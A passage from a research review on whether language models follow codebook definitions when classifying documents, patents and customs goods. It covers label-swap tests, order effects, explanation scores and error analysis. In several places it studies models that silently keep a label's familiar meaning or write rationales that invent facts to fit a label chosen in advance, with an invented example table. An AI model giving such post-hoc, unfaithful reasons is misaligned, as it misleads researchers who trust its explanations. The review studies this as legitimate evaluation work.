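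The other tests may have a milder form of the same problem. Mishra and colleagues took their datasets from Halterman and Keith and left the clarifications and examples in each codebook entry unchanged. In Halterman and Keith's version of the Pakistan codebook, the entry for assassination describes the murder of an imam as "an ASSASSINATION". Unless someone edited that line, the entry would still contain its old name after the swap, so a clean swap test has to rename every mention of every label.

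### All the permutations on four datasets

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tests every way of assigning the definitions to the label names on four datasets. One is e-SNLI, whose labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. The others concern hate speech, aspects of well-being in mental health posts, and whether evidence supports a claim. Three labels allow five wrong assignments, but three of these leave one label with its own definition, so the test is weaker than one in which every label gets a wrong definition.

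They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The second figure in each pair is the average over the wrong arrangements.

| Model | e-SNLI | Well-being | Hate speech | Claims and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
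| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Mohammadi and colleagues take the drops as evidence that models rely heavily on the definitions in the prompt. That reading makes sense only if they scored the answers against the original labels, and in that case the drops on e-SNLI look far too small.

A model that always followed the definitions would match the original label in two of the six arrangements for any item it understood. GPT-4's sample had equal numbers of each label, so if it followed the definitions, its average MCC over all six arrangements would be zero. Since its MCC was 0.83 for the correct arrangement, the five wrong ones would have to average −0.83/5, or about −0.17. GPT-4's actual average was 0.74, so it almost always kept the usual meanings of "entailment" and "contradiction".

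The definitions influenced predictions more on the specialised datasets. GPT-4's score halved on posts about well-being, where the classes are vaguer and the model probably has weaker learned associations. But confusion also lowers the score, and a single average doesn't show whether the model followed the new definition or picked a third label. Mishra and colleagues report four outcomes, which is more informative.

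Mohammadi and colleagues also kept the names but corrupted the definitions. A slightly incorrect definition of entailment required the hypothesis to be possibly true instead of necessarily true. A coder who applied this literally would label many neutral pairs as entailment. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the correct and the slightly incorrect definitions. Mistral-7B scored higher with the slightly incorrect definitions (0.48) than with the correct ones (0.40).

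### Changing the order and adding an exclusion

A swap is a drastic change to a codebook, and smaller changes reveal other problems. Halterman and Keith propose seven behavioural tests, the last of which is the swap. The first three only check basic abilities: whether the model returns labels from the codebook, and whether it can label a definition or an example copied word for word from the codebook. Three of the four models they tried did well on these, and they dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B.

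The next test changes the order of the entries. This shouldn't matter, because the order is not part of any definition, but all four models changed their labels for some documents.

He and colleagues measured the same effect alongside the benefits of a better codebook. The average macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the full set of definitions, examples and rules. Judging by these scores, the models made good use of the codebook.

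Yet when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in this best codebook, 21.2% of the predictions changed, while accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625. Changes from wrong to right (at most about 11% of all answers) and from right to wrong (at most about 10%) nearly cancelled out, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would miss the effect of the order. With the short definitions, reversing the order changed 25.5% of predictions.

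Halterman and Keith's test of exclusions is closest to what a formal definition requires. They added the note "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" to a codebook entry and a sentence in support of elephants to the document. A model passes only if it answers correctly in all four combinations of note and sentence, rejecting the label only when both are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did badly. Some of this is ordinary error, since a model that mislabels the unmodified document fails the test, but the test also catches models that detect the elephant and don't apply the rule.

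They also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones Mistral-7B used. The model was more accurate with only the label names than with the names and definitions. It was more accurate still with the complete codebook, so the clarifications and examples evidently helped. But because adding the definitions to the names lowered accuracy, the model is unlikely to rely on the definitions.

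### Fine-tuning and labelled examples

Fine-tuning usually makes a classifier more accurate, but not necessarily better at using definitions. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on the documents for each codebook, then repeated the swap test. Accuracy under the original codebook improved in all six cases.

Under the swapped codebooks, agreement with the original labels also rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the definitions fell for both models on US protests, by 3.9 and 3.0 points, and showed no reliable change in three other cases. It rose only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2.0 points, while agreement with the original labels rose there by 4.6 points.

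Each name has the same definition throughout ordinary training data, so a model can do equally well by learning what the definition says or by learning which texts usually get the name. Training on codebooks with randomly rearranged names would prevent the model from learning the second way, but none of these studies tried it. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B on several codebooks, hoping it would learn to follow codebooks in general, but it still did poorly on codebooks outside its training data.

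Labelled examples in the prompt have an even stronger effect. Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the documents most similar to the one being classified and added them to the prompt with their labels. With twenty such examples, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistan test set rose from 0.548 to 0.774. But a vote among the labels of those twenty examples, without a language model, scored 0.760. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels of similar documents rather than from better use of the codebook.

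They then swapped all the definitions but left the examples with their original labels. Mistral-7B's weighted F1, measured against the new definitions, was 0.021 to 0.025 on the three test sets. When they relabelled the same examples to match the swapped definitions, F1 rose to 0.485 to 0.704.

Examples can also override an unchanged codebook. When Mishra and colleagues swapped only the labels ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM in the examples, Llama-3.3-70B switched 79% of its predictions for those two classes, even though the prompt contained the correct definitions. A similar swap between two manifesto classes switched only 9% of predictions.

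Old examples are a hazard for anyone who revises a taxonomy. If a patent office narrowed a class but left earlier filings in the prompt as examples, the model could keep applying the old definition while quoting the new one in its rationales.

### Better explanations without better labels

Mohammadi and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with explanations written by people, using ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording. The table gives their e-SNLI results without definitions and with definitions plus a few worked examples.

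| Model | MCC for labels | ROUGE for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.17 → 0.24 |

All four models' explanations became more similar to the human ones, but their label predictions got worse. On hate speech, GPT-4's ROUGE score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while its MCC fell from 0.33 to 0.30.

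Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that explaining and classifying rely on partly separate processes, and that definitions influence explaining more easily than classifying. A simpler explanation is that the worked examples show the model how humans write explanations, and copying that style raises its ROUGE score. Definitions without examples lowered the ROUGE score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset for which it was measured, and raised it in two.

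The two scores sometimes improve together. On posts about well-being, definitions tailored to each post raised LLaMA-3's MCC from 0.29 to 0.44 and its ROUGE score from 0.04 to 0.40. ROUGE measures how closely an explanation resembles a person's, which is different from how well it matches the definition. Still, the results show that better explanations are poor evidence of better labels.

### Is it wrong to keep the familiar meaning?

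A model that keeps labeling protests as "protest" when the codebook defines the label differently may be acting sensibly. If a codebook defines "contradiction" as a case where the hypothesis must be true, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the codebook. A careful human coder would question the definition before applying it.

When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 completely incorrect definitions for e-SNLI, it flagged the conflict and refused to answer. None of the other models did so. A swap test should put such refusals in their own category, because counting them as invalid answers would penalise the most helpful response available.

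This defence applies only when a model points out the problem, though. GPT-4 answered without objecting to the incorrect definitions for the other three datasets. If a model substitutes the usual meaning without saying so, the researcher will believe that the data follow the codebook when they don't. The usual meaning is also often wrong for a particular project. For example, projects disagree about whether a rally in support of a president is a protest.

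Neutral label names avoid the conflict. If the protest definition is called LABEL_11, the name doesn't contradict the definition or hint at the answer. With neutral names, He and colleagues' models had a weighted F1 of 0.566 with the short definitions and 0.519 with the longer ones, compared with 0.105 and 0.081 after the swap. Some original names remained in these prompts too, but the difference is large. Even small models can match a report to a definition fairly well when no familiar name conflicts with it.

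Halterman and Keith also replaced the class names with neutral ones, and their models did worse. The original names had therefore supplied some of the information that should have come from the definitions.

A good score with neutral names doesn't prove that a model applies the whole definition. The model could recognise from the Pakistan codebook's wording that LABEL_8 means "riot", then apply the everyday sense of the word and ignore the exclusion of state forces. Patent and diagnosis codes aren't neutral names either. A model has probably seen H04L beside many patents on digital transmission, so a fair test would need invented codes.

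Another option is to hide the class names from the model. Hu and colleagues' entailment system gives its NLI model only hypotheses, then uses a table to convert the best one into a label. Swapping the names in that table would change every prediction to match.

### Definitions that are wrong but plausible

Changing a definition in a plausible way is a fairer test than swapping definitions. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to detect toxic messages using definitions from other datasets. For example, a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on someone's race, religion or gender might replace one that covers any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

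The models did respond to such changes. They flagged too few messages with narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many with broad ones, by 9 to 13 points. This is better evidence that models follow definitions than any of the swap tests give, although the task was a yes-or-no decision rather than a choice among many classes.

The models rated their own confidence at 85% to 91% on average with the borrowed definitions, and at 88% with the right one. Casanova and colleagues point out that this confidence may be reasonable, because it reflects certainty given the instructions. Even so, users can't rely on low confidence to reveal a bad definition.

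Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a definition fits the intended concept. With one borrowed definition of hate speech, accuracy was 82.6%, slightly higher than the 82.0% with the datasets' own definitions. A researcher who picked the definition with the highest accuracy could end up measuring a different concept from the one intended.

### Tests on 2026 models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Mistral-7B and the version of GPT-4 that Mohammadi and colleagues used date from 2023, and even Llama-3.3-70B is from 2024.

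In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested newer models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the new definition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the new definition did change their answers.

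The best current models can clearly let a definition override a word's familiar meaning, but the tests that show this use multiple-choice questions about single words. To apply a codebook, a model must also keep dozens of redefined labels apart, apply their exclusions, and fit them to a document that may contain the old names. No one appears to have published a swap test of a 2026 frontier model on a full codebook or an official taxonomy.

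Wu and Xiao's other experiments suggest that longer documents are harder. The researchers asked models questions about commercial contracts that give ordinary terms a special meaning. For example, "Trademarks" might mean only the names on an attached list. Giving the models the contract's definition corrected only about half of their errors. Some questions may need information from elsewhere in the contract, and some answer keys may be wrong, so the remaining errors may not all be failures to follow the definition.

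They also tried definitions that the model wrote from memory. On questions about invented workplace vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy was 69.9% without a definition, 96.6% with the official one and 70.8% with its own. Its own definitions corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. CEA also uses definitions that a model wrote from memory, but they should do less harm because models can define patent codes much better than invented jargon.

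### Adding rationales to a swap test

None of these swap tests scores the reasons models give. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models for a label and an explanation together, but reported explanation scores only for prompts with intact definitions or no definitions. In a study by He and colleagues, models reasoned step by step before answering and often kept the original label under the swap. The researchers didn't check whether the reasoning cited the new definition.

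Such a check would be easy to add. Suppose a swapped codebook gives the name MOBILIZE to the definition of protests, AID to that of military deployments, and PROTEST to that of material aid. The following answers to the report of Sidhoum's hunger strike are invented:

| Label | Reason | What the label and the reason follow |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILIZE | "He staged a hunger strike, which meets the definition of MOBILIZE." | Both follow the new codebook. |
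| PROTEST | "He staged a hunger strike against the security forces." | Both follow the old meaning. |
| PROTEST | "The definition listed under MOBILIZE fits his hunger strike." | The reason cites the right definition, but the label follows the old name. |
| PROTEST | "His hunger strike supplied material aid to prisoners." | The label follows the old name, and the reason invents a fact to fit the new definition. |
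| MOBILIZE | "He mobilised people against the security forces." | The label matches the new codebook, but the reason uses the everyday sense of the name. |

The invented aid is the most worrying case. That reason would pass a test of alignment with the current definition of PROTEST, and only a comparison with the news report would show that the aid was invented. It would also be strong evidence against process faithfulness, because the model kept the same label when the definition changed and changed only its reason.

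One number could summarise how often this happens:

G = P(the reason fits the label's current definition | the model kept the original label)

When a model keeps the original label, that label now has a different class's definition. If the classes don't overlap, the document doesn't meet that definition, so a reason that fits the definition must be false or badly stretched. G should therefore be close to zero if the model's explanations are honest. A high G would mean that the model adjusts its reasons to fit whatever definition is attached to the label it has already chosen.

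The judge of the reasons should see the definitions without the class names, because familiar names could sway it too. It would also be worth asking for the reason before the label in some runs and after it in others. In He and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised the swapped score from 0.081 to 0.152, still very low.

In a hierarchy, swapping the names of distant classes would contradict the headings above them, as when a definition of material aid appears under "material conflict". It's safer to swap only siblings, which inherit the same conditions from their parent. Residual classes should be excluded because their definitions depend on what their siblings are. Every cross-reference to a swapped class also needs the new code. If the class for billiard tables changed its code but the entry for games tables still gave A63D 15/00 as the code for billiard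 tables, the prompt would contain the same kind of contradiction that weakened He and colleagues' test.

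## Which errors appear when reason and definition come apart

Few published cases include both a wrong label and the model's full reason for it. Jiang and colleagues give two for patents, and researchers working on customs codes, emails and classroom talk give more. In most, the reason contains something true about the item but misses a particular part of the definition.

### What the reasons miss

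One patent covers a stretch of DNA that keeps genes switched on in plants. Seven of its twelve claims are for a plant or its seed, and the official class is A01H (new plants and processes for obtaining them). The model predicted C12N, which includes genetic engineering, and its explanation described the core of the invention as "DNA/RNA sequences and expression constructs".

Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to the model ignoring the plants and seeds, but the model's reason mentions both. The model treats the DNA as the main point and the plants as a use for it. This reason is true of the patent and fits the definition of C12N, so it would pass checks for both grounding and alignment. It also nearly fits the definition of A01H. The patent may well belong in both classes, and the reason doesn't explain why C12N should come first.

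The other patent is for a turbocharger, in which an engine's exhaust gas drives a turbine and the turbine drives a compressor. Its official class is F02M, which covers supplying engines with combustible mixtures or their constituents. The model chose F02C, gas-turbine plants, mistaking a component for a whole plant. In its reason for F02, it correctly called the invention "a combustion engine plant component". At the next level, it called the same invention "a gas-turbine plant configuration". A checker could catch this by comparing the reasons at different levels. Justifying F02M is harder, because neither an engine nor its air supply appears in the claims, so a reader has to know what a turbocharger is for.

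*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns customs codes by working through the Harmonized System in six fixed steps, quoting the notes it relies on. On 632 products from *HSCodeComp* (2025), a benchmark built from an online marketplace, the system's six-digit code differed from the benchmark's for 226. A language model and then a customs expert reviewed these cases. They found the system clearly wrong in only 34, preferred its code in 96, considered 83 open to dispute, and attributed the other 13 to faulty data.

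| Product | Wrong code | Better code | What the wrong code misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polylactic acid filament for 3D printers | 3907.70, polylactic acid | 3916.90, plastic monofilament | Form takes priority over material |
| Car air-conditioning filter | 4823.20, filter paper | 8421.39, filtering apparatus | A finished filter is an apparatus, whatever its material |
| Arduino circuit board | 8543.70, other electrical apparatus | 8542.31, integrated circuits | The exclusion from integrated circuits doesn't extend to this board |
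| Self-adhesive film for phone screens | 3926.90, other plastic articles | 3919.90, self-adhesive plastic film | A specific class takes priority over a residual one |

The benchmark has the wrong code for the screen film, and the system made the other errors. The filament is polylactic acid, so a reason that cites the material is true and matches the title of 3907.70, but the rule that form comes first is two levels higher, in the chapter notes.

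The audit also has mismatches. Zhang and colleagues count the system as wrong for giving a bicycle padlock the code 8301.10, then explain that 8301.10 is the code that names padlocks. The entry for a wire-mesh basket has the same problem. They publish only five of the 34 clear errors, so two of the five are doubtful. They also estimate the system's true accuracy at about 85.8%, counting the 96 preferred codes and the 13 data faults in its favour, but their counts give 81.5%.

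The Arduino error came from applying an exclusion too widely. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem. GPT-4o labelled about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects had succeeded. The label for mentors' engagement excludes emails that mention a mentor's view without evaluating the mentoring. Of 60 emails that received this label, 53% should not have, mostly because the model had misread the definition. The model also confused discussing a criterion with applying it, for example by treating a debate about whether Apache really has a certain rule as a judgment of whether a project complies with it.

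Other reasons are too general to separate similar classes, a weakness Jiang and colleagues mention in their own model. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from maths lessons, where models labelled what teachers said with one of six "talk moves". One model wrongly chose "keeping everyone together" and gave a reason that could describe almost any question in a lesson: "The teacher asks a question to ensure all students are following."

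In another case, a model's reason contradicts its label. "Restating" means repeating a student's words exactly, while "revoicing" means paraphrasing them. The model chose "restating" but explained that the teacher had repeated a key part, "changing the words", which fits revoicing. Comparing the reason with the two definitions would catch the error.

A model's reason can also fail to match the class definition when the label is right, as when Jiang and colleagues' model placed A01K in a "toys domain". The patents may have been for pet toys. Toys in general have their own class, A63H, so an examiner who trusted the reason might search for related patents in the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find errors like this in their audit, because they checked only the products on which the system and the benchmark disagreed.

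### At which level the errors happen

A patent code contains the codes of its parents, so a model's accuracy at each level shows where its errors begin. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the accuracies for section, class and subclass. The share of subclass errors that begin at each level is:

- section: (1 − a₁) / (1 − a₃)
- class: (a₁ − a₂) / (1 − a₃)
- subclass: (a₂ − a₃) / (1 − a₃)

On US patents, Jiang and colleagues' 7B model, which writes a reason at each level, correctly predicts 84.1% of sections, 71.8% of classes and 59.9% of subclasses, compared with 79.6%, 66.8% and 55.1% for GPT-5. The table gives the resulting split in rounded shares, along with the same calculation for a model trained only on labels and for European patents.

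| Model and patents | Wrong subclasses | Section already wrong | Wrong from the class | Wrong only at the subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model with reasons, US | 40.1% | 40% | 31% | 30% |
| 7B model trained on labels only, US | 43.5% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-5, US | 44.9% | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| 7B model with reasons, Europe | 49.9% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-5, Europe | 43.9% | 49% | 27% | 24% |

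Every model goes wrong most often at the section, even though there are only eight to choose from. The 7B model with reasons picks the wrong section for 15.9% of US patents. When the section is right, it picks the wrong class 14.6% of the time, and when the class is right, it picks the wrong subclass 16.6% of the time. Its error rate is therefore about one in six at each step, although in this dataset a section has about fifteen classes and a class only about four subclasses. Section titles are loose, and many inventions fit more than one. For the plant patent, the model wrongly chose the chemistry section over agriculture.

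This split limits which errors a checker can catch by comparing a rationale with the predicted subclass's siblings. The correct subclass is a sibling only when the class is right, as in about 30% of the 7B model's errors. The comparison could catch the turbocharger error, because F02C and F02M are siblings, but it would not include A01H for a patent labelled C12N. A checker therefore also needs candidates from other parts of the taxonomy, such as the model's next most likely predictions.

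Customs classification shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues' system disagreed with the benchmark on 226 products, and for 158 of them the two codes already differed at the four-digit heading. In 102 of those 158 cases, the benchmark's heading was among the system's final few candidates, but the system ranked another one first. Most of the heading disagreements therefore arose when the system compared candidates, not when it searched for them.

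### How serious an error is

The usual measure of an error's severity is the height of the lowest ancestor that the predicted and correct labels share. A greater height means a worse error. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) uses this measure for photographs. When a model predicts the wrong patent subclass, the height is 1 if the class is right, 2 if only the section is right, and 3 if the section is wrong.

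Researchers average these heights over the errors alone or over all predictions, counting correct ones as zero. On US patents, the 7B model averages 2.10 over errors and 0.84 over all predictions, while GPT-5 averages 2.19 and 0.99.

Average severity can mislead whether it is taken over errors or over all predictions. If a model that makes 100 errors of height 3 starts making another 100 of height 1, its average over errors falls from 3 to 2, although the model has become worse. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports that existing methods for reducing severity had mostly lowered this average by adding mild errors. The average over all predictions avoids that problem, but *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) points out that it favours models with fewer errors, whatever their severity. A fair comparison needs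 both the number of errors and their severity.

Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H2EDL*, made a classifier's errors less severe without making them more frequent. Their image classifier makes a separate decision at each branch of the taxonomy and multiplies the probabilities along each path, so a low probability for a manufacturer lowers the probability of all its aircraft. It also estimates how much evidence it has for each decision. On photographs of 100 aircraft variants from 30 manufacturers, it identified the variant correctly 54.9% of the time, about as often as an ordinary classifier that ignores the hierarchy (53.6%). When it got the variant wrong, it still had the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary classifier. Liu and Zhuang also trained a version that uses the hierarchy without the evidence estimates, but they don't report how severe its errors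 were, so it is unclear which part of the method helped.

On photographs of skin lesions, 70% to 74% of the errors began when the classifiers chose the wrong one of four broad groups. Giving them the right group raised accuracy from about 57% to 79%. This corrected only about half of the errors, because some images were then misclassified at a lower level of the hierarchy.

The distance between the predicted and correct classes in the taxonomy is a poor guide to the quality of the model's reason. The error on the plant patent has the maximum height of 3, although the reason is sound and the predicted class is defensible. The error on the turbocharger has a height of only 1, although the model mistakes a component for a complete power plant in its reason.

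### Whether reasons reveal errors

If wrong labels tend to come with a certain kind of reason, the reason can serve as a warning. Ahtisham and colleagues tested this on 63 transcripts of maths lessons that trained educators had labelled. They gave the definitions of the six talk moves to GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for a short reason whenever a model found a move. The models produced 30,300 labels with reasons.

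They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, to predict from the words of the reason alone whether the label was right. They trained it on 80% of the labels and tested it on the rest, which came from different lessons. It had an accuracy of 81.1%, a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 of 0.830.

The precision and recall seem to measure how well the program recognises correct labels, because Ahtisham and colleagues say that high recall avoids rejecting correct ones. If so, the figures imply that only about 54% of the labels were correct and that the program caught about 76% of the wrong ones. Catching those errors is useful, but a program that accepted every label would already have an F1 of 0.70.

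Part of the score may also come from recognising the talk move, because the reason usually shows which move the model chose and some moves are much harder to label than others. When the researchers trained a separate program for each move, F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy, 0.78 for restating and 0.48 for pressing for reasoning. It was 0.46 for getting students to relate to one another's ideas, compared with 0.15 for the general program.

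Ahtisham and colleagues also compared the language of right and wrong reasons:

- *Hedging.* Words such as "might" and "could" were more common in the reasons for wrong labels.
- *Talk about thinking.* So were words such as "think" and "realize".
- *Causal words.* Words such as "because" were more common in the reasons for right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12.
- *Contrast.* Words such as "but" and "however" showed no significant difference.
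- *Length.* Reasons for wrong labels were longer for most of the talk moves, but shorter for getting students to relate to one another's ideas.

The causal words can't help much in detecting errors. At these rates, a 22-word reason contains one in about 1 of 25 cases when the label is right and 1 of 38 when it is wrong. The hedging result also needs care. In the paper's example of a hedged reason, a teacher explains that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" is part of the lesson and doesn't express the model's doubt about its label. This wrong reason also contains the causal word "because".

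The words specific to each talk move are more relevant to definitions. For restating, "verbatim" and "exactly" indicated a correct label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" indicated a wrong one. The program had no access to the definitions, but by using these words it was in effect roughly checking whether the explanation matched the definition. Its F1 scores were above 0.85 on GPT-5 and o3, and 0.75 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ahtisham and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to detect as models write more fluently.

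Dunivin and colleagues used GPT-4o as a critic to check whether the reason for each label matched the label's definition. They gave it the email, the definition and the original reason, and told it to look for reasons that the definition didn't cover, especially reasons ruled out by its exclusions. The critic overturned a label only if no valid reason remained. For mentors' engagement, it found 84% of the wrong labels, and 79% of the labels it rejected were wrong. The estimated F1 for that label rose from 0.55 to 0.79 with the critic. For compliance with Apache's policies, all the labels it rejected were wrong, but it found only 58% of the wrong labels.

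These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same audited emails to identify the common errors and to test the critic. The critic also reread each email, and the researchers didn't test it without the original reason, so it may have found many of the errors just by classifying the email again.

Patil looked at which input words appear in explanations. DeepSeek-R1 classified 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news stories and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, with accuracy between 84.7% and 96.9%. For each text, a simple word-based classifier identified the five words or phrases that counted most towards its prediction and the five that counted most against it. The table gives the average share of these words and phrases that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned.

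| Texts | Words for: label right | Words for: label wrong | Words against: label right | Words against: label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more contrary ones on all three datasets. In Patil's detailed description of the method, however, the words count for or against the simple classifier's prediction, which may differ from DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek calls a business story "technology" and the simple classifier calls it "business", the word "software" counts as contrary evidence, even though it supports DeepSeek's label. The pattern may therefore mainly reflect disagreement between the two classifiers, which is a useful warning of an error but doesn't mean that the explanation undermines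 its own label.

### What causes what

Bad reasons and wrong labels can be linked in several ways. A model may write a bad reason and then choose the label that follows from it, or it may choose the wrong label first and then write a bad reason to justify it. A difficult document or a misleading label name could also cause both. An alignment check can flag errors in all of these cases, but training a model to write better reasons would improve its labels only if the reasons affect the labels.

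Three experiments could help to separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If bad reasons cause wrong labels | If wrong labels cause bad reasons | If difficult documents cause both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a correct reason before the model gives its label | More labels are right | No change | No change |
| Assign a right or wrong label and ask for a reason | No difference between the reasons | Wrong labels get worse reasons | No difference between the reasons |
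| Collect several answers to the same document | Worse reasons come with wrong labels | Worse reasons come with wrong labels | No link within a document |

The inserted reason must not name the class, because the model could then copy the name. Real models may combine these causes, so the results will rarely be as clear as those in the table.

Experiments of the first kind exist for mathematics and logic. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrupted a model's written steps, for example by changing digits, and checked whether the answer changed. They also changed the instructions to hint at a wrong answer. They call the structure a *causal chain* if only the steps affect the answer, and a *common cause* if only the instructions do. In a common cause, the steps merely explain an answer the model already favours. In the remaining structures,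 both affect the answer or neither does.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The figures below show the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 with their own reasoning steps and with corrupted ones.

| Task | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8% → 99.4% | 99.6% → 27.8% |
| Multiplication | 81.6% → 4.0% | 99.0% → 65.2% |
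| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 68.8% → 68.3% | 80.7% → 74.0% |

Whether a model depends on its written steps can vary by task. GPT-4 needed them for multiplication but not for addition. Patent classification may be more like addition, since Jiang and colleagues' models were about as accurate without writing reasons. If so, most bad reasons don't cause the wrong labels that accompany them.

Both studies kept the question fixed, so they can't show whether a difficult question causes errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Their categories also depend on statistical significance, so the fall in GPT-4's accuracy on another logic test from 68.6% to 63.7% with corrupted steps counts as no effect.

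*CausalSpatial* (2026) describes a simpler test, which changes the order of reason and answer for spatial questions about images. Models were not consistently more accurate when they answered before giving their reasons, so writing the reasons first did not consistently cause the errors. The paper suggests that the models misread the images and then wrote fluent reasons for their mistakes.

Reasoning can cause errors. *HSCodeComp* describes systems that predicted the right customs code, then criticised it too much and changed it to a wrong one.

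There is also some evidence that contrary words in the input cause wrong labels. When Patil removed these words from news stories, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 270 of the errors it made when random words were removed instead, but it also made 98 new ones. If contrary words also cause bad explanations, removing them should improve the explanations, but Patil didn't test this.

No study appears to have run these experiments with formal class definitions and scored how well the reasons match them. Collecting several answers for the same document would probably be the easiest experiment. Yoo and colleagues already have three labels with rationales for each patent. Comparing each rationale with the definition of its own label would show whether, for the same patent, the rationales that match better come with the right labels more often.
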